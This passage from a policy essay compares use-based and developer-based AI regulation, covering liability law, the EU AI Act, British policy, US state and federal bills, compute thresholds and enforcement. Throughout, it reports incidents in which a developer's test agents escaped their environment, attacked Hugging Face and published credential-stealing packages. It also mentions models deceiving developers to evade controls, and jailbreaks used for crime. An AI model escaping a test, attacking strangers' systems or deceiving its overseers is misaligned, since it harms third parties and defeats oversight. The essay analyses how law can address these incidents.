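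In the paper, the companies can also renegotiate their revenue shares after the government announces the rule. The developer then takes about 88% and invests 0.245, while the specialist only breaks even. Final safety is again 0.49.

A drop from 0.50 to 0.49 is small, but weaker rules can do more damage. With equal shares, the formulas imply that a minimum just above 0.375 would lower final safety to that level, a fall of almost a quarter. A minimum of 0.50 or more can't backfire, because a product that meets it is at least as safe as the unregulated one. Laufer and colleagues prove that in every game of this simple kind where both companies receive part of the revenue, some weak rule backfires.

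This isn't an argument against strict rules on applications. In the table, requiring the specialist to reach 1 produces the same final safety whether or not the developer also has a duty. The developer's duty changes who pays, because without it the developer makes its largest profit in the table and the specialist makes nothing. LeCun wants the law to spare small companies, but a strict rule on applications alone could put most of the cost on them.

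With duties at both levels, each company earns more than it would without any law. The companies couldn't achieve this just by promising each other to invest more, because the specialist moves last and would profit by breaking its promise if no law enforced it. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why some companies ask for regulation. LeCun suspects such companies of trying to shut out competitors. Some may be, but a company could also want a law that keeps its business partners from investing too little.

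These results are theoretical, and the paper has no data on real companies. The formulas assume that costs rise with the square of the investment, that revenue rises linearly, and that everyone obeys the law and knows everyone else's costs. The paper also includes simulations of nearly 50,000 versions of a game in which companies invest in performance as well as safety. Weak rules aimed mainly at the specialist could backfire there too.

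Two of the game's assumptions matter especially for AI. The first is that the specialist can make up for any safety the developer leaves out. A hospital that rents a model can't repair its training, and if the specialist can't do the developer's part, the case for a duty on the developer is stronger. The second is that safety earns money. This is reasonable for a medical adviser that gives correct answers, but customers may pay nothing extra for an agent that leaves strangers' servers alone. If the developer wasn't investing in that kind of safety to begin with, a weak rule can't make it invest less. The backfiring effect is therefore most plausible for faults that customers notice. It would be much more convincing with evidence that developers had cut their spending on safety after a law put duties on their customers.

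### Whether existing law is enough

Hacking, fraud and negligence were against the law before anyone built a language model. Howard's history of the internet suggests that governments do better to forbid particular wrongs than to control a general technology. But he doesn't think existing law is enough, and would also put duties on organisations that run very large systems.

Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, comes closer to that view, even though OpenAI's agents attacked his company. In a September 2026 interview with POLITICO, which the conservative website Townhall (2026) quotes, he doubted that governments need to "reinvent the wheel". He said the legal system already works well for cyberattacks and that governments should enforce the law and adapt it to AI. He had also called for meaningful penalties for AI cyberattacks, proportionate to the damage and the risk to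 society. Delangue has a business interest because his company hosts open models, but it would be odd for him, as the victim of an attack, to understate the need for protection.

Shavell's factors support his position fairly well in the case of the attack he suffered. The damage was limited, and OpenAI can afford to pay for it. OpenAI also knew much more about its agents than any regulator did. One lawsuit between two companies would cost less than a licensing system for the whole industry.

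The case for liability is weaker when it comes to the chance of a lawsuit. Hugging Face learned who had attacked it because OpenAI investigated and said so. A criminal wouldn't have come forward, and a careless developer might never have noticed the attack. Shavell writes that liability works best when victims can see how the harm came about. When finding out takes government effort, regulation may be better. A duty to keep records and report incidents would help victims sue, so it supports Delangue's approach as well as Bengio's.

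Hugging Face would also have to prove its case. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) points out that a developer's negligence may be hard to prove, because a court will ask whether the developer could have foreseen the harm, and agents can act unpredictably. The defence that the harm was unforeseeable should be much weaker for the next developer, since the industry now knows that a test can escape, but the first victim of each new kind of accident may go uncompensated.

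A developer may also be able to defend itself by showing that its competitors do the same thing. Under the English *Bolam* rule, a professional isn't negligent if a responsible body of opinion in the profession accepts what he did. American courts usually treat industry custom as evidence rather than a complete defence. Still, if every laboratory tests its agents in similarly leaky environments, a victim will find it harder to show that one of them was careless. A legal standard for test environments would let the court judge the developer against something other than industry practice.

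Negligence law also gives companies too little reason to limit how much of a dangerous activity they carry on, because a company that takes reasonable care pays nothing for the accidents that still happen. Shavell mentions research and development as something courts would find difficult to include in a standard of care. A developer might test each agent carefully and still run far too many of them. Strict liability would correct this, and courts already apply it to especially dangerous activities, such as the use of explosives. It would also help victims who can't prove carelessness, but it wouldn't fully compensate those whose losses exceed the developer's assets.

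Misuse is harder for existing law to deal with than the Hugging Face attack was. If someone uses a jailbreak to get help with a crime, the developer can argue that the user caused the harm. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* suggests that the developer would then have to identify the user, prove the jailbreak and perhaps show that its safeguards were good enough. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) goes much further and would protect developers from tort claims (civil lawsuits brought by victims) over users' misuse, in return for joining a private system of oversight. The protection covers only misuse by users, so a developer whose own agents escaped from a test would remain liable.

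Delangue's approach is therefore reasonable for harms that victims can trace to a solvent company, but it does much less about catastrophes or criminals who use downloaded models.

### What each party can do in practice

A party may be the least-cost avoider in theory but lack the information or tools to act. The host of a model, the organisation that runs it on its computers for others, can see which accounts send suspicious requests and can limit or close those accounts. OpenAI and Anthropic host their own models, and cloud companies host models from many developers.

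In *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024), Klyman compared the rules that 30 developers impose on their users. Together the policies contained 127 different restrictions. Twenty-six developers prohibited disinformation and the same number prohibited harassment, but only seven explicitly prohibited uses related to weapons. Klyman found that developers rarely reveal how they enforce their policies and that enforcement is difficult in practice. Strict enforcement can also keep out researchers and prevent useful work.

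The study is more than two years old, and monitoring may have improved since, but it shows why a government might not want to rely on a developer's published policy. At that time, the EU's AI Act required developers of general-purpose models to disclose their policies but not to enforce them. China's rules went further and required providers to act against illegal use, for example by suspending a user's service.

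A developer that keeps the weights can also vary the safeguards by customer, for example by giving security professionals abilities that it withholds from the public. Anthropic sells one model under two sets of safeguards, as Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. The manufacturer of an electric motor, by contrast, can't watch what a customer does with the motor and then weaken it remotely.

Deployers can limit what an agent can access, but they often can't tell whether it will behave differently when it runs into an unfamiliar obstacle. Users can choose a lawful purpose for the agent and check its results, but they have the least control over everything else.

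Publishing the weights ends most of the developer's control. Twelve of the 30 developers in Klyman's study had published the weights of their main models. Their licences still forbid harmful uses, and more than 3,000 models on Hugging Face carried Meta's Llama 2 licence. But the licence doesn't let Meta see what people type into a model on their own computers. The developer can still be the least-cost avoider before publication, by testing the model and removing dangerous knowledge where that is possible. After publication, preventing harm is mostly up to others.

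Companies that host open models could prevent some of the harm. Very capable models need expensive hardware, so many people rent access from these hosts. Requiring hosts to watch for misuse would cover those users and still let developers publish their models freely, which makes it a good compromise for someone who shares LeCun's view. It wouldn't cover a criminal group that can afford its own chips, or anyone using a model small enough to run on a laptop.

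### What developer duties would cost

The evidence on the cost of complying with AI laws is poor. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) repeats estimates that complying with the EU's AI Act could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems and models and raise their development costs by up to 17%. It also notes that companies face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide revenue, which gives them a reason to obey the letter of the law while avoiding as much of it as they can.

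These numbers are estimates of the most that compliance might cost, not measurements of what companies have spent. They also seem to come from 2021 studies of the European Commission's first draft, which regulated high-risk uses and didn't yet contain duties for general-purpose models. If so, they are better evidence of the cost of the rules LeCun prefers than of the cost of the ones he opposes.

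The two estimates would affect small companies differently. A fixed cost of €400,000 would be 40% of the budget for a €1 million product, but far below 1% of the cost of developing Google's Gemini Ultra, which one estimate puts at roughly $130 million. LeCun warns about this disproportionate burden on small companies. An extra 17% would cost the small company €170,000 and Google about $22 million, so neither would gain much of an advantage. Tests and audits probably have both fixed and proportional costs, since a more capable model needs more testing.

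Supporters of developer duties reply that a threshold can exempt small companies altogether. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* argues that rules for models above a very high level of computation wouldn't burden individuals, small organisations or research centres that fine-tune existing models. The paper would still count very extensive fine-tuning, such as fine-tuning that used 15% as much computation as the original training, so that a large developer couldn't escape its duties by doing more of the work after the original training.

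*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) also considers thresholds based on a developer's size, such as its number of employees, because a small company may not have the staff to comply. It compares AI thresholds with American air-pollution law, under which some kinds of plants need a permit if they could emit 100 tons of a pollutant a year and others only if they could emit 250. Those permits depend on how much a plant could pollute rather than how many people it employs, and AI thresholds should likewise depend on how much harm a model could do. A laboratory with 40 employees and a very dangerous model is what Shavell's theory calls judgment-proof, meaning it could not pay for the harm it might cause. Exempting it because it is small would remove the duty from the kind of company that liability deters least.

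Thresholds that exempt small companies also don't fully protect them. Suppose a duty to limit access leads Meta to stop publishing its best models. A startup that built its product on those models would have no legal duties, but it would have to rent a model from a larger company or use an older one. *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025) includes this benefit of openness in its economic model, where more open AI is cheaper to adopt and improve, although users pay more to run it themselves. LeCun's objection about small companies is more convincing for this loss of access than for paperwork.

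Research could suffer in a similar way. A threshold exempts scientists who train small models, but it still affects those who need to study the weights of a leading model, because nobody will publish them. Access for approved researchers would help some of these scientists, but they would then depend on the company or agency that approves them, which is a problem for anyone who wants to criticise that company.

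Relying on the courts to hold developers liable also burdens newcomers. Shavell notes that when judges misjudge how much care a company took, companies may take excessive care to avoid losing a lawsuit. A startup can't easily budget for that uncertainty and might prefer a short list of required tests, especially if passing them counted in its favour in court. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* accepts that more liability would make it harder to enter the industry, but it cites scholars who expect a few companies to dominate anyway because of the economics of AI. If they are right, liability law is less to blame for that dominance, though the dominance is still as worrying.

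Exempting open models is the most direct way to protect them, but it would give some developers a reason to publish weights that they would otherwise have kept private. In the economic model of openness, a developer pays a regulatory cost unless its model is open enough to qualify for an exemption. The added openness may be a benefit for ordinary models, since more people can use and study them, but for a model that can take over a company's network, the exemption would encourage a step that nobody can reverse. A legislature could avoid this by excusing open developers from duties that they can't perform after publication, such as monitoring users, while still requiring them to test a very capable model before they publish it.

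## How lawmakers have combined the two approaches

The European Union's AI Act contains something close to that compromise. Developers who publish a model's weights under a free licence are exempt from some of the paperwork, unless the model is among the most capable. The European Commission's original proposal, from April 2021, had no rules for general-purpose models.

### Intended purpose in the EU's AI Act

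The 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by their intended purpose, a term from product-safety law for the use the seller intends, as described in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. The proposal banned a few purposes, such as social scoring by public authorities, and classed others as high-risk. A system could be high-risk either because it was part of a product, such as a medical device, that already needed an outside safety assessment, or because its purpose was on a list that included hiring, credit scoring and policing. Whoever put such a system on the market had to manage its risks, check the quality of its training data, document how it worked and make sure a person could oversee it.

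A general-purpose model doesn't fit this scheme because its developer has no particular use in mind. A developer that described its model as a tool for producing text would have had no high-risk duties, because it had not stated a high-risk purpose. Those duties would have fallen on the company that turned the model into a hiring filter. That company would have had the hardest job despite knowing very little about the model, and would have had to vouch for training data it had never seen. The proposal also required companies to consider foreseeable misuse, but only for systems that were already high-risk. LeCun thought the draft too restrictive, but it divided responsibility much as he recommends.

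Legislators added a section on models to the EU AI Act after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, as LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* recounts. Under the Act, passed in 2024, a developer that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market must document it, tell companies that build on it what it can and can't do, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training has taken more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Their developers must test them (including by attacking them), reduce the serious risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

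The Act kept the rules based on purpose as well. For the three products built on one model, the result looks like this:

| | 2021 proposal | 2024 Act | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring filter | High-risk | High-risk | Duties postponed to December 2027 |
| Medical adviser | High-risk if medical-device law requires an outside assessment | The same | Duties postponed to August 2028 |
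| Coding agent | No high-risk duties | No high-risk duties | No high-risk duties |
| The model inside all three | No duties | Documentation, plus testing and incident reports if it poses systemic risk | Duties enforceable since August 2026 |

The Act does not list writing software as a high-risk purpose, so its only substantial duties that address the danger of the coding agent breaking into a stranger's server fall on the developer.

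The order in the last column is the reverse of the order in which legislators wrote the rules. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force in July, postponed most of the high-risk duties. The Commission had proposed a delay because the technical standards companies would use to comply were not ready. Bans on the worst uses have applied since February 2025. They include a ban, with exceptions, on police use of live facial recognition in public places, which is close to the rule LeCun wanted in 2021.

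The delay suggests that detailed rules for many uses are harder to put into practice than rules for a few dozen developers. Someone has to work out separately what adequate oversight means for a hiring filter, an exam marker and a border check. The delay doesn't show that the rules for developers protect people better.

Adding those rules late caused another problem. A developer must report a "serious incident", but legislators wrote the definition for systems with an intended purpose and didn't adapt it to models. The definition covers death, serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. LawAI points out that "property" here seems to mean physical objects, so on a literal reading OpenAI had no duty to report the attack on Hugging Face. The Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity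 breaches to the list, but the guidelines don't bind the courts.

### Britain's regulation by context

The British government's March 2023 white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, adopted LeCun's approach almost in his own words, proposing to regulate the use of AI rather than the technology. For example, a chatbot that answers questions for an online clothes shop should not face the same rules as a similar one that helps doctors make diagnoses. Existing regulators would apply five principles, including safety and fairness, in their own fields, though at first no new law would require this.

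Eleven months later, in its response to the public consultation, the government conceded that "highly capable general-purpose AI systems" were a problem for this approach. Such a system can create risks in many fields at once, and no single regulator is responsible for all of them. The government also said that existing laws mostly apply to the organisations that deploy a system, and that these organisations may be badly placed to find or reduce the risks inside it. It expected that a few developers would eventually need binding duties, but wanted to understand the risks better before it legislated.

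This concession is better evidence against a purely use-based system than most outside criticism, because the ministers who made it had designed the system and wanted it to work. But they didn't act on it. A new government promised in July 2024 to legislate for developers of the most powerful models, but its September 2026 update on AI policy still listed no such bill. In practice Britain remains close to LeCun's principle, although developers cooperate with the AI Security Institute's tests.

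### Two kinds of American state law

American states have passed both kinds of rule, usually in separate statutes. Texas shows how much the burden of a use-based rule depends on its wording. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), the policy analyst Dean Ball and the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan describe an early Texas bill, HB 1709. It would have required companies to write risk plans and impact assessments for any AI that could materially affect someone's access to a job, a loan or another important service. An employer who advertised a vacancy on social media might have needed both documents, because the site's software determines who sees the advertisement.

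Texas passed a much narrower law in June 2025. It forbids people to develop or deploy AI with certain intentions, such as encouraging suicide or discriminating unlawfully. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it. The law spares careful companies a lot of paperwork, but it does very little about accidents, such as the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which nobody at OpenAI intended.

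Colorado has also retreated from its 2024 law, which would have required developers and deployers to take reasonable care that AI didn't discriminate in important decisions. In May 2026, before those duties took effect, the governor signed a replacement that relies mainly on notices. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, said the new version removes "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

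California has banned employers from letting AI alone decide to dismiss a worker. LeCun's principle works best for rules like this. An inspector doesn't need to know anything about the model to check whether a person made the decision, and the rule will still make sense when the models change.

Other state laws cover the developers of frontier models, the most capable models at any given time. California's SB 53 applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its stricter requirements apply to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 are similar. The three laws mainly require developers to publish their safety plans and report certain incidents, whatever their customers use the models for. None of the three states requires a licence, and their laws are far less strict than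 what Bengio proposed in 2023.

### Bills that would leave only uses to the states

Members of Congress have tried to divide the two kinds of rule between the states and the federal government. An earlier proposal would have stopped the states from enforcing most AI laws of either kind for ten years. The Senate removed it from a budget bill in July 2025 by 99 votes to 1, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

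In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, the draft would have overridden for three years any state law "specifically targeting the development of AI models". States could have kept their laws on the use or deployment of AI, as well as laws that apply to everyone. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the draft could have overridden the California, New York and Illinois laws on frontier developers.

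The draft used LeCun's distinction between development and use, but its sponsors still wanted to regulate development. The draft would have required large developers to publish safety plans, hire licensed auditors and report serious incidents to a federal centre. One sensible reason to regulate models nationally and many uses locally is that a company trains a model once and sells it in all fifty states, while a rule about hiring affects employers in the state that passes it. This reason doesn't depend on whether models are dangerous in themselves.

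The line between development and use would still have led to disputes in court. If a state required the maker of a hiring filter to test it for bias before selling it, the rule would be about hiring, but a vendor that had fine-tuned a model for the filter could argue that the state was regulating model development. 203 state lawmakers feared arguments like this and warned that the industry would "almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court", as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports.

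Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers regarding outside audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risks. States could still regulate deployers and users, protect children and set rules for what their own agencies buy. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the ones the bill addresses.

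The bill would go well beyond those laws in an emergency. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days unless the Secretary renewed it. A government that followed LeCun's principle could not have this power. The bill also differs from Bengio's proposals. The Secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing, while Bengio wants developers to prove that a potentially dangerous model is safe. Under *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), an order would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acted together with them, so it seems unlikely to reach an unconnected person who was already running a downloaded copy.

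The bill has not become law. In November, after Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress, Trahan published a revised outline under which federal rules would be a minimum and stricter state laws would stay in force. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. On 2 December there was still no comprehensive federal AI law, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026).

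The White House has also been an obstacle. In June, Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) noted that the White House was sceptical of strict requirements on companies. In February, it told the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a state bill that would have made large developers publish safety plans and report incidents. The bill cleared a Utah House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate.

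### Where to set a threshold

A law on developers has to specify the few it covers, and nearly all of these laws do so with a threshold. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* distinguishes four things a threshold can measure. Some of the examples in the table come from the laws above.

| What it measures | Example | When the developer knows the answer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | $500 million in annual revenue (SB 53's heavier duties) | Before training | A small company can train a dangerous model |
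| The cost of training | 10²⁵ operations (EU) or 10²⁶ (California) | Before training, as an estimate | Cost predicts danger poorly |
| The model's abilities | A score on a test of finding software flaws | After training | Experts disagree about which tests to trust |
| The model's impact | At least 10,000 registered business users in the EU, one of the Act's alternative criteria | After deployment | Precautions in training and testing come too late |

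As the column on timing shows, the measures closest to the danger, a model's abilities and its impact, become available only after the developer has made most of the important decisions. A legislature can't sensibly base a requirement to guard a training run on test results that the finished model will produce months later. It can base the requirement on the run's expected cost, but the rule will then cover some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones.

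The California Report proposes using computation, if at all, as an initial filter to pick out developers for a closer look. That is probably the best use for it. Companies already estimate computation for their own budgets, and the businesses that run the computers may be able to check the figure. But developers need less computation every year to build a model with a given level of ability, and the figure leaves out the computation a model does while people use it.

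Legislators can reduce the problem by making thresholds easy to change. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, points out that the European Commission can amend the AI Act's thresholds without new legislation, while SB 53 requires only an annual reassessment. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk for other reasons, such as its test results. This flexibility makes the law harder to evade, but a developer near the threshold can't be sure in advance which duties it will have.

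### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose basing duties on a company's own characteristics, since they think the model is the wrong thing to measure. For example, they suggest covering anyone who spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of general-purpose AI.

They argue in part that computation has become hard to define. Training runs often fail and restart from an earlier point, and a law would have to settle whether the repeated work counts. It would also have to settle whether to count computation used to produce artificial training data or to keep training a model after its release. Even with a clear definition, a threshold might miss the models that matter. OpenAI's o1-mini, released in September 2024, could outperform many frontier models in coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in California's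 SB 1047.

A rule that applies to each new model has to define when a model is new, which is hard because developers constantly fine-tune, combine and extend the models they have. Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid this problem by having each company report at regular intervals on dangerous abilities in any AI it is training, storing or running. Between those reports, the company would also report any decision likely to make its AI much more capable.

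Ball and Ramakrishnan's strongest argument is that some dangers don't lie in any single model. A foreign government might steal the method for training a powerful model, or an employee might sabotage the software that monitors for dangerous behaviour. A developer could also have a skilled agent with no knowledge of biological weapons and a weaker model with that knowledge, and the two might be dangerous only together. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare this with banking, where a failure in a bank's procedures can suddenly make a safe product risky. By contrast, a drug rarely becomes more dangerous because of something its manufacturer does after it leaves the factory.

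The attack on Hugging Face fits this account well. A year earlier, Ball and Ramakrishnan had asked whether hundreds of small models working in parallel were safer than one large model just because each had taken less computation to train. At OpenAI, about 1,200 agents shared their discoveries, and staff let the test continue after an alarm. An inspector who examined only the research model's weights would not have learned that staff had let the test continue. It is also unclear whether that model had crossed California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. LawAI therefore wants frontier developers to report incidents that involve any of their general-purpose models, including unfinished ones.

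A company might try to avoid the duties by splitting its spending among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply convincingly that courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, and that so few companies work at the frontier that the trick would be obvious. They have more trouble with dangerous models from companies that spend less than the threshold. The California Report warns against ordinary measures of company size for this reason, citing DeepSeek as a small company that built a very influential model. A threshold based on AI spending leaves out large companies that are only trying the technology, but it still misses a dangerous model that was cheap to build.

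Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they do not have a very good answer if dangerous abilities spread widely. They expect society would then have to invest heavily in protecting its infrastructure, and they worry that strict controls on who may possess a model would threaten personal liberty. Open models are perhaps a year or less behind the best closed ones, so dangerous abilities may spread widely before long. Regulating the largest companies would give everyone else some warning before that happens.

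The proposal doesn't specify how strict the duties should be. They could range from publishing information to constant inspection like that of nuclear power stations. It would spare startups and most university laboratories, which answers part of LeCun's complaint about regulatory capture. But it conflicts directly with his exemption for research, because the amount of research a company does would determine whether the duties apply to it.

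The FRONTIER Act combines the two kinds of trigger. It covers a developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Heavier duties apply once a developer and its affiliates have spent $1 billion on AI development over three years and have revenue above $50 million. The heaviest duties begin at $10 billion in spending and $5 billion in revenue, and only developers that meet those thresholds must hire a licensed outside organisation to judge whether their precautions are adequate. A cheap model therefore still falls outside the Act if its training stays below 10²⁶ operations.

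### What enforcement has shown so far

New York City's rule on hiring software shows how hard a use-based rule can be to enforce. Since July 2023, employers there who use certain software to screen applicants have had to commission a yearly audit for bias and publish the results. Wright and colleagues, whose 2024 study the California Report cites, looked for these audits at 391 employers and found 18. The other 373 weren't necessarily breaking the law, because each employer decides for itself whether its software plays a large enough part in its decisions to be covered. An outsider therefore can't tell an employer who ignored the rule from one who was exempt.

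The city did little to find out. New York's state comptroller reported in a 2025 audit that city officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. His auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations. These results suggest that rules on uses are unlikely to work without inspectors, but they are weak evidence about rules that a well-funded regulator enforces, such as those for drugs.

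Rules for frontier developers have a shorter, mixed record. OpenAI reported the attack on Hugging Face to the EU's AI Office. But according to LawAI, it did not report a May 2026 incident in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software library, with hundreds of packages. Some of the packages tried to steal users' passwords and other credentials. OpenAI has not said whether it reported a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. LawAI suspects that uncertainty about the scope of the reporting duty is partly to blame. All three incidents happened before the Commission gained the power to impose fines, so they are a poor test of what the duty can achieve now.

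California's reporting rules would probably have missed the attack on Hugging Face. SB 53 has four categories of reportable incident, and LawAI finds that three of them apply only after physical harm has occurred. A developer that loses control of a model, for instance, has to report it only if someone dies or is injured. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, which the developer judges for itself. California's governor has since ordered officials to recommend a broader definition.

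New York City's rule for employers covers a use of AI, and the reporting duties for developers cover models, but they have the same weakness. The company decides whether the rule applies to it, and the regulator has few ways to check. Clear definitions and officials with the power to inspect would help with either kind of rule, but changing whom the law covers would not fix the problem.

Nobody has yet measured whether any of these laws reduces harm. In California, published safety plans are weak evidence of the law's effect, because several developers were publishing them before the law required it. The EU's main duties for high-risk uses won't begin until December 2027. LawAI recommends that developers in California report every autonomous cyberattack by a model and every case in which a model gets around its developer's controls, whether or not anyone is hurt. Regulators would then at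 least have a yearly count of such incidents.
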